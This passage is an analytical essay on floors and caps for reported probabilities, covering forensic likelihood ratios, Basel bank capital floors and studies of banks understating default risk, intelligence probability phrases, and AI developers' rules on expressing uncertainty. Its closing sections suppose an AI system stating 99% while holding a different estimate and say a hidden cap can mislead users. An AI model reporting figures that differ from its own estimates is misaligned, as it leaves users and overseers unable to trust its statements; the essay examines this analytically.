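Forensic scientists call such limits conservative, but the lower limit can hurt an innocent suspect. If other evidence puts the odds at 100 to 1 in favor of the sample being the suspect's, and the correct likelihood ratio is one in a million, the probability should fall to 0.01%. A lower limit of 1/181 leaves it at about 36%.

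The limit can still improve the average score. At even prior odds, reporting a likelihood ratio of 270 instead of one million adds about 0.005 bits to the penalty when the larger ratio points the right way and subtracts about 11.8 bits when it is misleading. The limit therefore improves the average score if more than about one case in 2,200 is misleading, and a laboratory with 500 test pairs cannot tell whether its errors are rarer than that.

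Limits also make different cases look the same. For the deepfake system, Guo and colleagues found an upper limit of about 98 and a lower limit of about 1/231, with 36% of the calibration images outside them. Adding five invented misleading results instead of one lowered the upper limit only to about 81, but raised the share of images outside the limits to 46%.

Courts often combine several pieces of evidence, and limiting each likelihood ratio separately does not hold their product to the same limit. Three independent ratios capped at 270 multiply to almost 20 million. If the correct ratios were each 10,000, their product would be a trillion, so the caps understate each ratio by a factor of about 37 and the product by a factor of about 50,000.

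A more serious error occurs when the pieces of evidence are related. Suppose an unknown caller leaves two messages and the software compares each with the suspect's voice. If the suspect is innocent but happens to sound like the caller, both comparisons will be misleading. Multiplying 270 by 270 gives 72,900, even though the second message may add almost no evidence. The court needs the probability of the second result given the first, just as a nuclear analyst does for related operator errors.

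### Whether the ratio already includes the uncertainty

Some Bayesian statisticians object to adjusting the ratio at all. In their view, the ratio expresses a belief based on the available data, not an estimate of some true value, so it has no margin of error. An expert who has averaged over the uncertainty about the curves has already allowed for it. More data might change the ratio, but they don't see that as a reason to adjust it now.

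*The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations* (2024) shows how a likelihood ratio can include uncertainty about an expert's error rates. Alice hears an expert, Bert, report an identification, but she has no data on how often he is right. She averages over the error rates she considers possible and gets a probability of 8/15 for this report if the samples share a source and 2/15 if they don't, so her likelihood ratio is 4. If Bert then supplies validation results, her ratio moves toward the one in his data, and more results move it further.

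In a simpler case, Bert can report only a match or no match. In tests, he reports a match for 80% of same-source pairs and for no different-source pairs. If Alice estimates both rates with Laplace smoothing, her ratio for a reported match is 9 after ten tests of each kind, 81 after a hundred and 801 after a thousand, so the amount of test data limits the ratio without a separate rule.

DNA experts face a similar problem with profiles from the Y chromosome, which fathers pass to sons almost unchanged. A suspect's profile often matches the crime sample but doesn't appear in the database, so its observed frequency is zero. *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (Cereda, Corradi and Viscardi, 2026) compares nine ways to calculate a likelihood ratio in such cases. One adds the crime sample to a database of n profiles and gives a ratio of n + 1. A Bayesian version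 gives (n + 3)/2. With 1,000 profiles, the ratios are 1,001 and about 500. Each method gives the same ratio for every unseen profile, so it loses the distinctions between them, as clipping does.

Brenner's method also counts the profiles that appear only once. If 900 of the 1,000 do, there must be many rare profiles, and the ratio is 1,001²/100, or about 10,000. The choice of method changes the ratio twentyfold. All nine assume that the laboratory made no mistakes. If it wrongly reports a match once in every 1,000 comparisons of different people, the ratio for a reported match cannot exceed 1,000, however rare the profile.

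In *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?*, Morrison and Enzinger reject the Bayesian objection. They argue that a likelihood ratio has a true but unknown value once the expert has specified the hypotheses, population and measurements, and that experts should report how precise their estimate is.

The face data give a more practical reason for limits. The Bayesian method allowed for uncertainty about the average and spread of the bell curves, but not for the possibility that the scores did not follow a bell curve. Its results were clearly biased, and some ratios were more extreme than 10,000 or 1/10,000. Limits based on how the system actually performed can catch this kind of error.

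The objection is correct that experts risk counting the same uncertainty twice, by averaging over it and then reporting the lower end of an interval. Morrison and Poh avoid this by using measures of precision only to decide whether a system is good enough for casework, not to reduce its ratios again.

### Validating the systems

A well-calibrated system should give different-source pairs a likelihood ratio of r or more at most 1/r of the time. Hannig and Iyer (2021), in *Testing for calibration discrepancy of reported likelihood ratios in forensic science*, derive this from the fact that the average ratio for such pairs should be 1. Checking the average directly is unreliable because much of it can come from a few huge ratios that may not appear in the test. Hannig and Iyer instead estimate how far the reported ratios overstate or understate the evidence, with a confidence interval. Direct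 evidence for a ratio of one million would still take millions of different-source comparisons.

Systems are hard to compare using the published studies. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that 80 reported Cllr. Only 45 of those 80 also separated calibration errors from failures to tell the two kinds of pairs apart. None of the DNA publications reported Cllr. For voices, the values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98, partly because the studies used different data. Van Lierop and colleagues recommend public benchmark datasets.

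Laboratories can now follow a standard procedure to build a likelihood-ratio (LR) system. *From data to a validated score-based LR system* (Leegwater, Vergeer and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the steps for practitioners with glass data and the Netherlands Forensic Institute's software.

Vergeer ranks the main types of system using proper scoring rules. Systems that model the measurements directly tend to do best, while those that reduce each comparison to one score lose information but are easier to build. All types do better on average than the prior odds alone. This is a good argument against banning the simpler systems, but it depends on every system being well calibrated, and calibration is hardest to confirm for the largest likelihood ratios.

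The reliability of a limit also depends on how closely the test data match the case. The deepfake detector did well on images from the collection used to develop it. On other collections, the chance that a fake got a higher ratio than a real image was only 62% to 78%, where guessing would give 50%. The original images support a ratio of 98, but that could be far too high for images made another way, so a laboratory has to calculate new limits from data that resemble the case.

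## Bank regulation: minimum default probabilities

Banks have a financial reason to report low default probabilities, because a bank whose borrowers seem unlikely to default is allowed to hold less capital (the money from shareholders and past profits that absorbs losses). International rules therefore set a minimum for the default probabilities that banks can use.

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes these rules. They let a bank calculate its required capital from its own estimates if its supervisor approves. One of those estimates is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and gives everyone in a grade the same probability. Most banks can't use their own estimates, so they use fixed weights that supervisors choose.

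### From a probability to an amount of capital

For a loan to a large company with an effective maturity of 2.5 years, the Basel Committee's formula for the required capital, as a share of the loan, comes to

L × (s − p) × m

Here p is the estimated default probability, L is the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default, and s is the default probability in a terrible year, one worse than 999 years out of 1,000. The formula subtracts p because capital is meant for unexpected losses, not for the ordinary ones. The terrible-year probability is

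s = N((G(p) + 3.09√R)/√(1 − R))

where N(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and G reverses N. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together and equals 0.12 + 0.12e^(−50p), so it is highest for the safest borrowers. The last factor, m, adjusts for the length of the loan:

m = 1/(1 − 1.5(0.11852 − 0.05478 ln p)²)

Suppose a bank lends a company $10 million without collateral and estimates a default probability of 0.05%. If the bank uses the Committee's standard loss figure for such a loan, L is 40%. R is then about 0.237, s is about 2.04% and m is about 1.75. The required capital is 0.40 × (0.0204 − 0.0005) × 1.75, or about 1.4% of the loan ($140,000).

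The next table repeats this for other estimates. Every row except the first rescales results published by the Basel Committee, which assume a 45% loss.

| Estimated default probability | Capital without a floor | Capital with a 0.05% floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $54,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.03% | $103,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.05% | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| 0.5% | $495,000 | $495,000 |
| 2% | $817,000 | $817,000 |

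### The minimum values

The Basel Committee's rules for these estimates, called the *IRB approach*, used to set the floor at 0.03% for loans to companies and other banks. The floor is now 0.05% and also applies to most retail loans. It is 0.1% for credit cards and similar accounts on which customers carry a balance. There is no floor for loans to governments or for any part of a loan that a government guarantees.

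The original floor was meant to keep capital requirements from falling too low and to account for the trouble banks have checking such small estimates. By the rule of three, a bank would have to observe 10,000 borrowers for a year without a default to support a probability of 0.03%, or 6,000 to support 0.05%. Even that would not be enough if the economy did well that year. Small estimates are also hard to check for governments, which seldom default, so their exemption from the floor needs some other justification.

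The higher values were a response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel Committee's *Basel III* (2017) explains that many people lost faith in the capital ratios banks reported, and that the Committee's own studies found worrying variation in how banks measured risk. The Committee's *Reducing variation in credit risk-weighted assets* (2016) had proposed floors "to ensure a minimum level of conservatism". Its *Finalising Basel III* (2017) says that banks have an incentive to minimize the risk weights their models produce, and that some loans that rarely default cannot be modeled reliably.

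The new values were due to start in 2022, but the Committee postponed them to 2023. Basel standards have no legal force until a country adopts them, and Grant Thornton's *The Tower of Basel III* describes adoption in the EU, the UK and the US as fragmented. The EU has applied its version since January 2025. The UK's starts on 1 January 2027, according to reference tables from OpenAfterHours, so British banks still use the old rules at the end of 2026.

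### What the floor costs the safest borrowers

With a floor of 0.05%, a loan with a default probability of 0.01% requires the same capital as one at 0.05%. For the $10 million loan, the floor raises the capital requirement by $86,000, to 2.6 times what it would be without a floor. Raising the floor from 0.03% to 0.05% accounts for $37,000 of the increase.

The effect on lending depends on the cost of capital. Suppose capital costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than deposits. Without a floor, lending to the safer borrower saves the bank about $6,900 a year in capital costs and $1,600 a year in expected losses. If the riskier borrower pays $5,000 a year more in interest, the bank earns $3,500 a year more by lending to the safer one. With the floor, the capital costs are equal, and the bank earns $3,400 a year more by lending to the riskier one.

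The floor can therefore push an honest bank toward the riskier loan. In a 2016 letter to the Committee, the Institute of International Finance, which represents the banking industry, supported the aim of reducing variation but warned that the proposals would create anomalies for better-quality borrowers. The objection is fair, although the industry had an interest in making it. The harm is small, since both borrowers in the example are very safe. A bank would have to switch to the riskier loan 2,500 times to expect one more default a year.

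The case for the floor is stronger if the bank is dishonest. Without a floor, lowering an estimate from 0.05% to 0.01% would save $86,000 in capital. Lowering one from 2% to 1.96%, the same change in percentage points, saves only about $5,000. The formula therefore rewards small understatements most at the bottom of the range, where they are also hardest to detect from default records. A floor removes this reward, because the capital formula uses 0.05% even if the bank reports 0.01%. Some floored training rewards, by contrast, encourage false certainty.

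### Why a bad record is not proof

Larger understatements can be hard to detect by counting a year's defaults, because a recession hits many borrowers at once. Suppose a bank reports a default probability of 0.5% for a large group of loans, and 2% of them default in a year. If defaults were independent, bad luck would almost never produce a rate four times the estimate. But with the correlation in the Basel formula, a large group with a true probability of 0.5% would have a default rate of 2% or more in about one year in 20.

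A bank can therefore blame the economy for one bad year, sometimes correctly. Researchers have avoided this problem by comparing estimates made at the same time under different incentives.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany. German banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so for a while the capital required depended on the bank's estimate for some loans but not others. According to Plosser and Santos, whose study is discussed below, the design relied on borrowers with loans of both kinds. The banks reported lower default probabilities for the loans whose capital depended on the estimate, yet those loans were more likely to default.

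Behn and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper, published as a European Central Bank working paper, that the default probabilities that banks estimated for regulation were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. This gap is 10 to 20 times the current floor. If a bank reports 0.5% when the actual rate is 1% to 1.5%, its required capital is 25% to 34% too low.

The gap between actual and estimated defaults depended on how supervisors set capital requirements. A recession could explain defaults above the estimates, but it doesn't easily explain that pattern. The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also found higher interest rates on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests that the banks knew these loans were riskier and charged for it. The published study adds that banks with more to gain understated risk more. Together these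 results are good evidence that banks deliberately understated risk, although they cannot prove what anyone at a particular bank intended.

### Different estimates for the same borrower

Several banks often share one large loan, and American supervisors collect each bank's estimate of the borrower's default probability. In *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2014) compared each bank's estimate with the median for the same loan in the same quarter. The data covered 15 banks and 14,870 loan facilities to 7,569 borrowers, from the second quarter of 2010 to the third quarter of 2013.

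Banks with less capital tended to report lower default probabilities than banks with more capital, by as much as 1 percentage point. That difference could change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by 33%. (The Basel rules set minimum capital as a percentage of this value.) Slides for *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* give a reduction of up to 20%. The figure depends heavily on the starting estimate. Lowering the estimate by 1 point cuts the capital requirement by 34% if the estimate was 1.5%, but by only 20% if it was 2%.

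The relationship remained when Plosser and Santos looked at changes within each bank, so it cannot be explained by a permanent difference in caution between banks with little capital and their rivals. It was also stronger for large loans, risky borrowers and privately held companies. This pattern would be expected if banks were trying to reduce their capital requirements, because a low estimate saves more capital on a large loan and outsiders know less about a private company.

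The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged than those of high-capital banks did. A bank that believed its own estimates would normally use them to set prices, so this suggests that low-capital banks did not fully believe theirs.

The study's main weakness is that it compares banks' estimates with one another instead of with defaults. Each loan had estimates from only 2.4 banks on average. If two banks report 1% and 2%, the median is 1.5%, and the first bank looks too optimistic even if 1% is correct. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, during which their estimates did not determine their capital. This should have weakened their incentive to report low estimates, so it doesn't explain the result.

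Other research suggests the problem is less uniform. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, studied nine large American banks and found that only a few set default probabilities consistently above or below the median bank's. Many did differ consistently in their estimates of L, the share lost in a default. Banks also disagree for honest reasons. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, links part of the spread in estimates to differences between credit models and finds more disagreement on larger loans.

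### What the floor misses

The banks in these studies understated default probabilities even though the Basel standard already set a floor of 0.03%. The median estimate in Plosser and Santos's data was 0.7%, so even a floor of 0.05% would not have affected most of the loans.

Suppose a bank makes 1,000 loans of $10 million each. The true default probability is 2%, but the bank reports 0.5%, which lowers its required capital from $817 million to $495 million. The floor has no effect because 0.5% is ten times the minimum. In the severe year that the formula is designed for, about 19% of the loans would default and the bank would lose about $760 million. If it had reported 2%, its required capital would have covered this loss.

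Raising the floor to 2% would correct the estimates for these loans but make the estimates for all safer loans too high. A loan with an estimated default probability of 0.01% would then require $817,000 in capital instead of $140,000, and the bank would have no reason to measure any risk below 2%. As with the parcels, the estimates are of little use to the recipient when the floor is above most of them.

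A floor on p also doesn't limit how low a bank's estimate of L can be. The required capital is proportional to L, so a bank that estimates L itself could cut the requirement by more than a third by reporting 25% instead of 40%. The Committee has therefore set separate floors for L, including 25% for unsecured company loans, and stopped banks from using their own estimates of L for loans to other banks and large companies.

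The 2017 reforms also set an output floor, which prevents a bank's total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what the supervisors' fixed weights would give. If the 1,000 borrowers have no credit rating, their fixed weight is normally 100%. For a bank with no other assets, the floor would then raise required capital from $495 million to $580 million, recovering about a quarter of the missing $322 million.

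For such a bank, the output floor works like a minimum default probability of about 0.7%, roughly 14 times the explicit minimum. But the floor applies to the total, so a bank can offset an understatement if it has other assets that count for more under its own models than under the fixed weights. The floor can also penalize a bank whose borrowers really are very safe.

A leverage ratio is an even simpler rule, requiring capital of at least 3% of a bank's assets and other exposures, whatever their risk. For each $10 million loan, the bank must hold $300,000, more than twice what the 0.05% floor produces. This firmly limits how much a bank can gain by calling everything safe, but it would not help in the example, because it requires only $300 million and the bank already holds $495 million. It also requires the same capital for a loan with a 0.01% default probability as for one with a 2% probability,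 which can encourage banks to take more risk.

In a review of this research, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) favour simpler rules such as leverage ratios, combined with strong capital requirements. They make a good case that complicated rules give large banks more room to manipulate the result. But the example suggests using a leverage ratio alongside risk-based requirements, since neither is enough on its own.

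### Checking an interested forecaster

Plosser and Santos note that the rules set no specific penalty for a bank whose model performs badly. They suggest that the expected penalty for false reporting has to exceed the gain. In the example, understating the risk reduces the bank's required capital by $322 million. If that capital costs 8 percentage points a year, the bank gains about $26 million a year. If supervisors have a 10% chance each year of proving the understatement, the fine would have to be more than $260 million for each year of false reporting.

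Supervisors can also check a bank's estimates by comparing them with other banks' estimates. But if they question only the banks that differ from the median, a bank may report what it expects the others to report. The estimates could then agree and all be too low. Comparisons therefore work best together with default records from several years, including bad years.

A floor on any forecast would have the same weakness if the forecaster had a stake in the answer. Suppose an AI developer may release a product only if it estimates the chance of serious harm at below 2%. A developer that believes the chance is 3% has a reason to report 1.9%. A 1% floor would not change that report, but an independent estimate might.

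### Machine-learning models and the higher floors

A bank that estimates default probabilities with machine learning still has to meet the minimum requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, and the floor applies whatever method the bank uses. A more flexible model may rank borrowers better, but checking a probability of 0.01% still takes about 30,000 borrowers without a default.

Machine learning also makes it easy to build many versions of a model, which lets a bank understate risk without falsifying anything, by choosing the version with the lowest estimate. Suppose a group of loans has a true default probability of 1%, and a bank builds 20 versions whose estimates vary independently around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The lowest of the 20 will be about 0.81% on average. Choosing it reduces the required capital by about 8%, although each version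 might look reasonable to a supervisor who saw it alone. A floor of 0.05% would not prevent this. The supervisor could instead require the bank to keep every version and, before calculating the capital, choose between them by their accuracy on loans that none of them had used.

The studies by Behn and colleagues and by Plosser and Santos use data from before the increase from 0.03% to 0.05%, so they don't measure its effect on lending. Researchers could study that effect by using the different starting dates in the EU and the UK. For companies that banks had rated below 0.05%, they could check whether interest rates rose in the EU after January 2025 compared with similar companies in the UK. They would also need to compare companies rated just above 0.05%, because the EU changed many other capital rules on the same day.

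## Limits on certainty in words: intelligence reports and AI behaviour guidelines

American intelligence analysts must describe how likely something is using phrases from a fixed list, and no phrase on the list means 0% or 100%.

The list is part of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues to all US intelligence agencies. The directive has two sets of terms for the same seven ranges.

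| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

Without agreed meanings, such phrases can mislead. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from 1961, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

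Congress demanded better standards for intelligence analysis in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) introduced them in 2007 and revised them in 2015. They are meant to ensure that readers understand what the analyst intended and that reviewers can later check whether it was accurate. ODNI also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The probability scale is therefore meant to make judgments clearer rather than more cautious, and ODNI gives no reason for ending it at 1% and 99%.

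The missing 1% at each end matters when analysts assess many rare events. Suppose the true risk of an attack next month is 0.1% at each of 200 embassies. The closest phrase is "almost no chance". A reader who takes that to mean 3%, the middle of its range, would expect six attacks instead of 0.2. The reader also couldn't tell these embassies from one with a 4% risk, which gets the same phrase.

ODNI separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI's directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst with weak evidence for a small probability can therefore report low confidence without changing the probability, whereas a floor builds the doubt into the probability. But a decision-maker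 still has to combine the two, and "low confidence" doesn't specify how far to move the probability.

### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasts lose when expressed on such scales. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 yes-or-no questions covered events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a certain date.

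The researchers replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band and recalculated the Brier score. On the ICD 203 scale, 40% became 32.5%. Forecasts of 0% and 100% went in the outer bands and became roughly 3% and 97%. The researchers also tried seven equal bands, which an older intelligence guideline used, and two bands, which give about as much detail as the phrase "we judge that". The table gives the median across questions.

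| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Increase, ICD 203 bands | Increase, seven equal bands | Increase, two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.162 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.100 | 0.9% | 2.4% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 1.7% | 10.2% | 141.7% |
| All | 0.121 | 0.9% | 1.2% | 22.1% |

Rounding hurt the best forecasters most because their forecasts contained the most information. The average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 probability bands. Education, numeracy and thinking style made almost no difference to this ability once the researchers controlled for accuracy, but an hour of training in probability helped.

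On the ICD 203 scale, though, the typical loss was small for everyone. The means for superforecasters look misleadingly bad, at 6.1% for the ICD 203 bands and 562% for two bands. With two bands, every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so no Brier score can exceed 0.5625. A 562% increase on the superforecasters' average score of 0.093 would give 0.616, which is above that limit. The figure must therefore be an average of the percentages for individual questions, and easy questions can dominate it. If a superforecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 3% raises the Brier score from 0.0001 to 0.0009, an increase of 800% but only 0.0008 points.

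The study probably understates how much is lost in practice when forecasts are put into words. It assumes every reader takes each phrase to mean the middle of its range, so it would not capture a mistake like Kennedy's. It also provides no evidence about forecasts several years ahead, since the average forecast was made only 76 days before its question closed.

### How much of the loss comes from the extremes

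The researchers broke the losses down by the size of the original forecast, but only for the seven equal bands. The next table shows the median change for the lower half of the scale. The upper half is almost a mirror image. A negative number means rounding improved the score.

| Original forecast | Superforecasters, Brier | Superforecasters, log | All, Brier | All, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% | 32.2% | 55.0% | −0.5% | −7.5% |
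| 15–28% | 12.1% | 9.4% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| 29–42% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
| 43–56% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Friedman and colleagues conclude that the value of precision doesn't depend on extreme forecasts. The table supports this, because rounding also made mid-range forecasts less accurate, but superforecasters lost far more accuracy when forecasts near 0% or 100% were rounded. Friedman also told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which tracks the risk of mass killings, that precision helped especially with very rare events.

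Comparing the two seven-band scales gives further evidence that most of the superforecasters' loss did not come from the middle of the scale. ICD 203 has much narrower outer bands than the equal scale, 5 points instead of 14, and wider bands between 20% and 45% and between 55% and 80%. The superforecasters' loss was about a sixth as large with ICD 203 as with the equal scale, whereas it should have been larger if most of it came from the middle.

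For forecasters as a whole, rounding the extremes improved the median score, but this is not good evidence for a floor. Their lowest forecasts may have been too low, but the improvement could also come from forecasts that rounding moved closer to zero. For example, rounding to the middle of a band turns a 10% forecast into 7.1%. This improves the score whenever the event doesn't happen, but a floor would never lower a forecast.

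The choice of score matters most at the ends. For a calibrated forecaster, rounding p to m adds (m − p)² to the expected Brier score, wherever p is on the scale. Under the log score, the expected loss grows by

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m))

The next table applies both formulas to the ICD 203 bands.

| Original forecast | Rounded to | Added Brier loss | Added log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
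| 0.1% | 3% | 0.0008 | 0.026 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 0.0006 | 0.003 |
| 40% | 32.5% | 0.0056 | 0.012 |

Rounding a 40% forecast worsens the Brier score nearly seven times as much as rounding a 0.1% forecast, but it worsens the log score less than half as much. Rounding to ICD 203's bands therefore appears to reduce accuracy only slightly, partly because the published test of the bands uses the Brier score.

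The study's log scores can't show whether a 1% floor is a good idea either, because the "original" forecasts in that comparison already had one. About 19% of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, and the researchers changed these to 1% and 99% before calculating the log scores.

The roughly 170,000 forecasts of 0% or 100% would be a useful test of a 1% floor and a 99% cap. These limits would improve the forecasts' average Brier score if more than one in 200 was wrong. However, the forecasts came from at most 380 questions, so they amount to far fewer than 170,000 independent cases.

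### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI developers also write rules about how their models should express doubt. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to be forthright about their confidence and to clarify uncertainty when necessary. By default, a model must not deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. The section on objectivity also warns against "excessive qualifications" when a question has a clear answer.

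An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, from April 2025, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from a model's mistakes, along with avoiding the mistakes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the *Model Spec* again on August 18, 2026, and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

Anthropic has published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI model Claude to have. According to its announcement, the constitution discusses "the high standards of honesty" expected of Claude. Anthropic also gives Claude more specific guidelines, which should never conflict with the constitution. A rule against stating probabilities above 99% would fit among those guidelines, but Anthropic would first have to show that the rule is honest.

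None of these passages sets a numerical limit. They call for honesty about uncertainty, which could mean giving a probability of 60%, 99% or 99.99%, depending on the question.

### A belief or a policy

Suppose a developer has told an AI system never to state a probability above 99%, and the system estimates a 99.9% chance that the retailer's parcel will arrive. Its estimate rises to 99.99% when the courier scans the parcel at the local depot, then falls to 99.2% when the van breaks down. The system answers 99% each time, even though the estimated risk of the parcel not arriving is 80 times higher after the breakdown than after the scan. Its answer therefore reflects the developer's rule rather than its own estimate.

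A tester who can't see the system's own estimate could repeat the questions without the instruction. If the answers then vary between 99% and 100% in line with the evidence, the instruction was hiding real distinctions. The tester could also check the system's decisions. At a 1% risk of loss, it should pay $5 to insure goods worth $1,000. If it states a 1% risk but regularly declines the insurance, it is probably acting on a lower estimate. One such decision proves little, because models can be inconsistent for other reasons.

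A 99% answer can also be sincere. If a system has a record showing that one in a hundred of its past 99.9% forecasts failed, it has good reason to lower the next one to 99%. *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative*, an essay about Claude's statements on its own nature, similarly distinguishes a model that expresses uncertainty because training penalized confident claims from one that has considered the reasons for uncertainty and agrees with them. For forecasts, this suggests giving the model its error record instead of a maximum probability. The record could also lead it to treat parcels and elections differently, which a single maximum can't do.

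The number 91 is 7 × 13, so it isn't prime. A model with a 99% cap would have to assign a 1% chance that it is, even after checking the multiplication. This example is close to the exception Lindley made for matters of logic.

Training can blur the distinction, because a model trained with a clipped reward may have no better estimate than the one it reports. An instruction, at least in principle, leaves the system's estimate intact, so the system can report it again once the instruction is removed.

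Under the October 2025 *Model Spec*, a developer could impose a cap openly or secretly. Explicit instructions override the default rule against misleading users, and in one of OpenAI's examples a model follows a developer's instruction not to tell a user which model it is based on. A hidden cap can still mislead users, because someone who hears only "99%" can't tell whether the $5 insurance is worth buying. Saying "more than 99%" would avoid this problem. It stays within the limit and is true whether the estimate is 99.2% or 99.99%.

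### A limit in the model

When the model applies the limit, nobody who uses the forecast afterwards can see the original number. The retailer also can't find out whether the limit is needed, because the parcels it has recorded at "1%" include groups that should have very different loss rates.

The receiving system may then correct the number a second time. Suppose the retailer's software shrinks every forecast with a slope of 0.75 because an earlier model was overconfident. Suppose also that insurance now costs $20, so it is worth buying when the probability is above 2%.

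| Correction to a 0.1% risk | Recorded risk | Insure at $20? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | No |
| Model's 1% floor only | 1% | No |
| Software's slope only | 0.56% | No |
| Both | 3.1% | Yes |

The retailer would not buy insurance after either correction alone, but the two together raise the estimated risk thirtyfold, so it does. If the software instead extremizes the forecast, moving it closer to 0 or 1, it can undo the model's floor.

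A limit that depends on the model following it may also fail. OpenAI tested how well its models follow the whole *Model Spec* and found overall compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A model would probably follow a simple numerical rule more reliably than this, since the tests cover everything from tone to safety, but a line of code that clips the number would apply the limit every time.

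The argument for a limit in the model is that it covers people who have no such software. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a flight will leave on time acts on the answer with no record of how often the model has been wrong, and nothing adjusts the number before they see it. The limit also covers the customers of small companies that never considered the problem.

This is a good reason for developers to correct overconfidence in the model, but a weaker reason to cap forecasts at 99%. Such a cap would have corrected almost none of Claude's overconfidence on KalshiBench. Even where a cap applies, few travellers would plan differently after hearing 99% instead of 99.9%. They would learn more from being told that the model had not checked today's cancellations.

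Recent evidence about how users react is limited. OpenAI writes in its notes on the March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that the model now produces fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing", and attributes the changes to user feedback. People seem to dislike both too much hedging and too much certainty. But this is evidence about what users like to read, and the notes include no figures on whether anyone made better decisions after the change. A developer could test how wording affects decisions by showing some users 99.9%, others 99% and others "more than 99%", then comparing how many take a precaution that is worthwhile at a 1% risk but not at 0.1%.

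### A limit in the receiving system

A receiving system can store both the original forecast and the adjusted one, with a note of the rule that changed it. The retailer's record might read "forecast 0.1%, used 1%, floor of 1%". If parcels with a 0.1% forecast do go missing only once in a thousand cases, the retailer can drop the floor and recalculate its old decisions.

It can also use the same forecast differently for different purposes. The retailer could use its best estimate of the risk to decide on the $5 insurance, and still write "less than 1%" in a message to the customer.

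The main weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on the recipient. Many companies have too few outcomes to estimate how often a 0.1% forecast fails. The developer can test the model on thousands of questions, so it is often better placed to measure the error, though not to judge how much a mistake would harm each customer. It could publish the failure rates and let the recipient set the limit. Anyone who passes the number on also has to include the note about the floor. If the retailer sends only "1%" to an insurer, the insurer will take it for a forecast and may raise it again.

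Ordinary users have something like a receiving system, because a chat app sits between them and the model. The developer could have the model send its original estimate to the app, which could show "more than 99%" and keep the estimate for later checks. This works well when the number has its own field. It is harder in a paragraph of advice, where the model may have written "you don't need insurance" because its estimate was 99.9%, and changing only the number would not change that advice.

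OpenAI's rules already allow a limit to vary with the user. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), each policy and instruction has a level of authority that determines which one applies when they conflict. A developer could therefore make "more than 99%" the default in conversation and let explicit instructions override it. The traveller would get the cautious wording without asking, while the retailer's software could request the original 0.1%.
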